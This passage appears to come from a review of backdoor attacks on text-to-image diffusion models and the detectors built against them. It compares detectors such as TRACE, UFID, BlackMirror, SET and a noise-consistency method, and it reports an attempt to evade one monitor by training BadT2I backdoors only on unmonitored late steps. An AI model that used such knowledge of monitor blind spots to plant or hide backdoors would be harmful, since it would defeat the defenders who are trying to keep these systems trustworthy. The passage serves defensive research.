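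- **A different guidance setting.** Users can often choose how strongly the prompt steers the picture. The backdoor still worked every time when this setting changed, but detection deteriorated because the clean statistics no longer applied. Collecting separate clean statistics for each setting restored it.
- **Avoiding the monitored steps.** They trained BadT2I backdoors only on the late steps that the detector ignores, and the attack never succeeded. Late steps mostly refine detail, so they cannot add a new object. An attack that only alters texture might still work there, but they tested only BadT2I's inserted patch.

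The detector reads values that the generator computes anyway, so it needs no extra images. Wang and colleagues report an average of 8.3 denoising steps per check, compared with 200 for UFID. That average can only apply to prompts flagged early, because the defender must run all the monitored steps before clearing a prompt. The defender needs access only to the generator's noise predictions, not its parameters, but a commercial service would have to agree to share those predictions.

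### When triggered inputs are more stable

| Test | Defender changes | Defender compares | Triggered inputs are | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, background | Scene behind the objects | Confidence in each object | More stable | Public pictures |
| TRACE, foreground | Position of a pasted stop sign | Detected objects and their confidence | Less stable | Public pictures |
| UFID | Words added to the prompt | Whole pictures | More stable, if the target is a fixed picture | Clean prompts, to set the threshold |
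| BlackMirror | Words removed from the prompt | Unrequested or missing content | More stable | None |
| SET | Attention scores | Size of the shift in response | Different, usually less stable | 1,000 clean prompts |
| Temporal noise consistency | Nothing | Noise predictions at neighbouring steps | Less stable | 500 clean prompts |

The stability that SCALE-UP relies on also appears in object detectors and image generators when the defender measures what the attacker fixed, such as a falsely detected person or an unrequested cat. Measuring the whole picture hides this stability if the rest of the picture can vary. Measurements inside the generator can show the opposite, since the generator may reach a stable output through unusual internal steps.

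SET doesn't need to predict the direction because it flags anything far from its clean examples, but this also makes unfamiliar clean prompts look suspicious. Wang and colleagues checked for a related problem by taking their clean statistics from pictures of faces or dogs instead of everyday scenes, and accuracy stayed above 93%. SET has had no comparable test, and it especially needs one because it is sensitive to the number of clean prompts.
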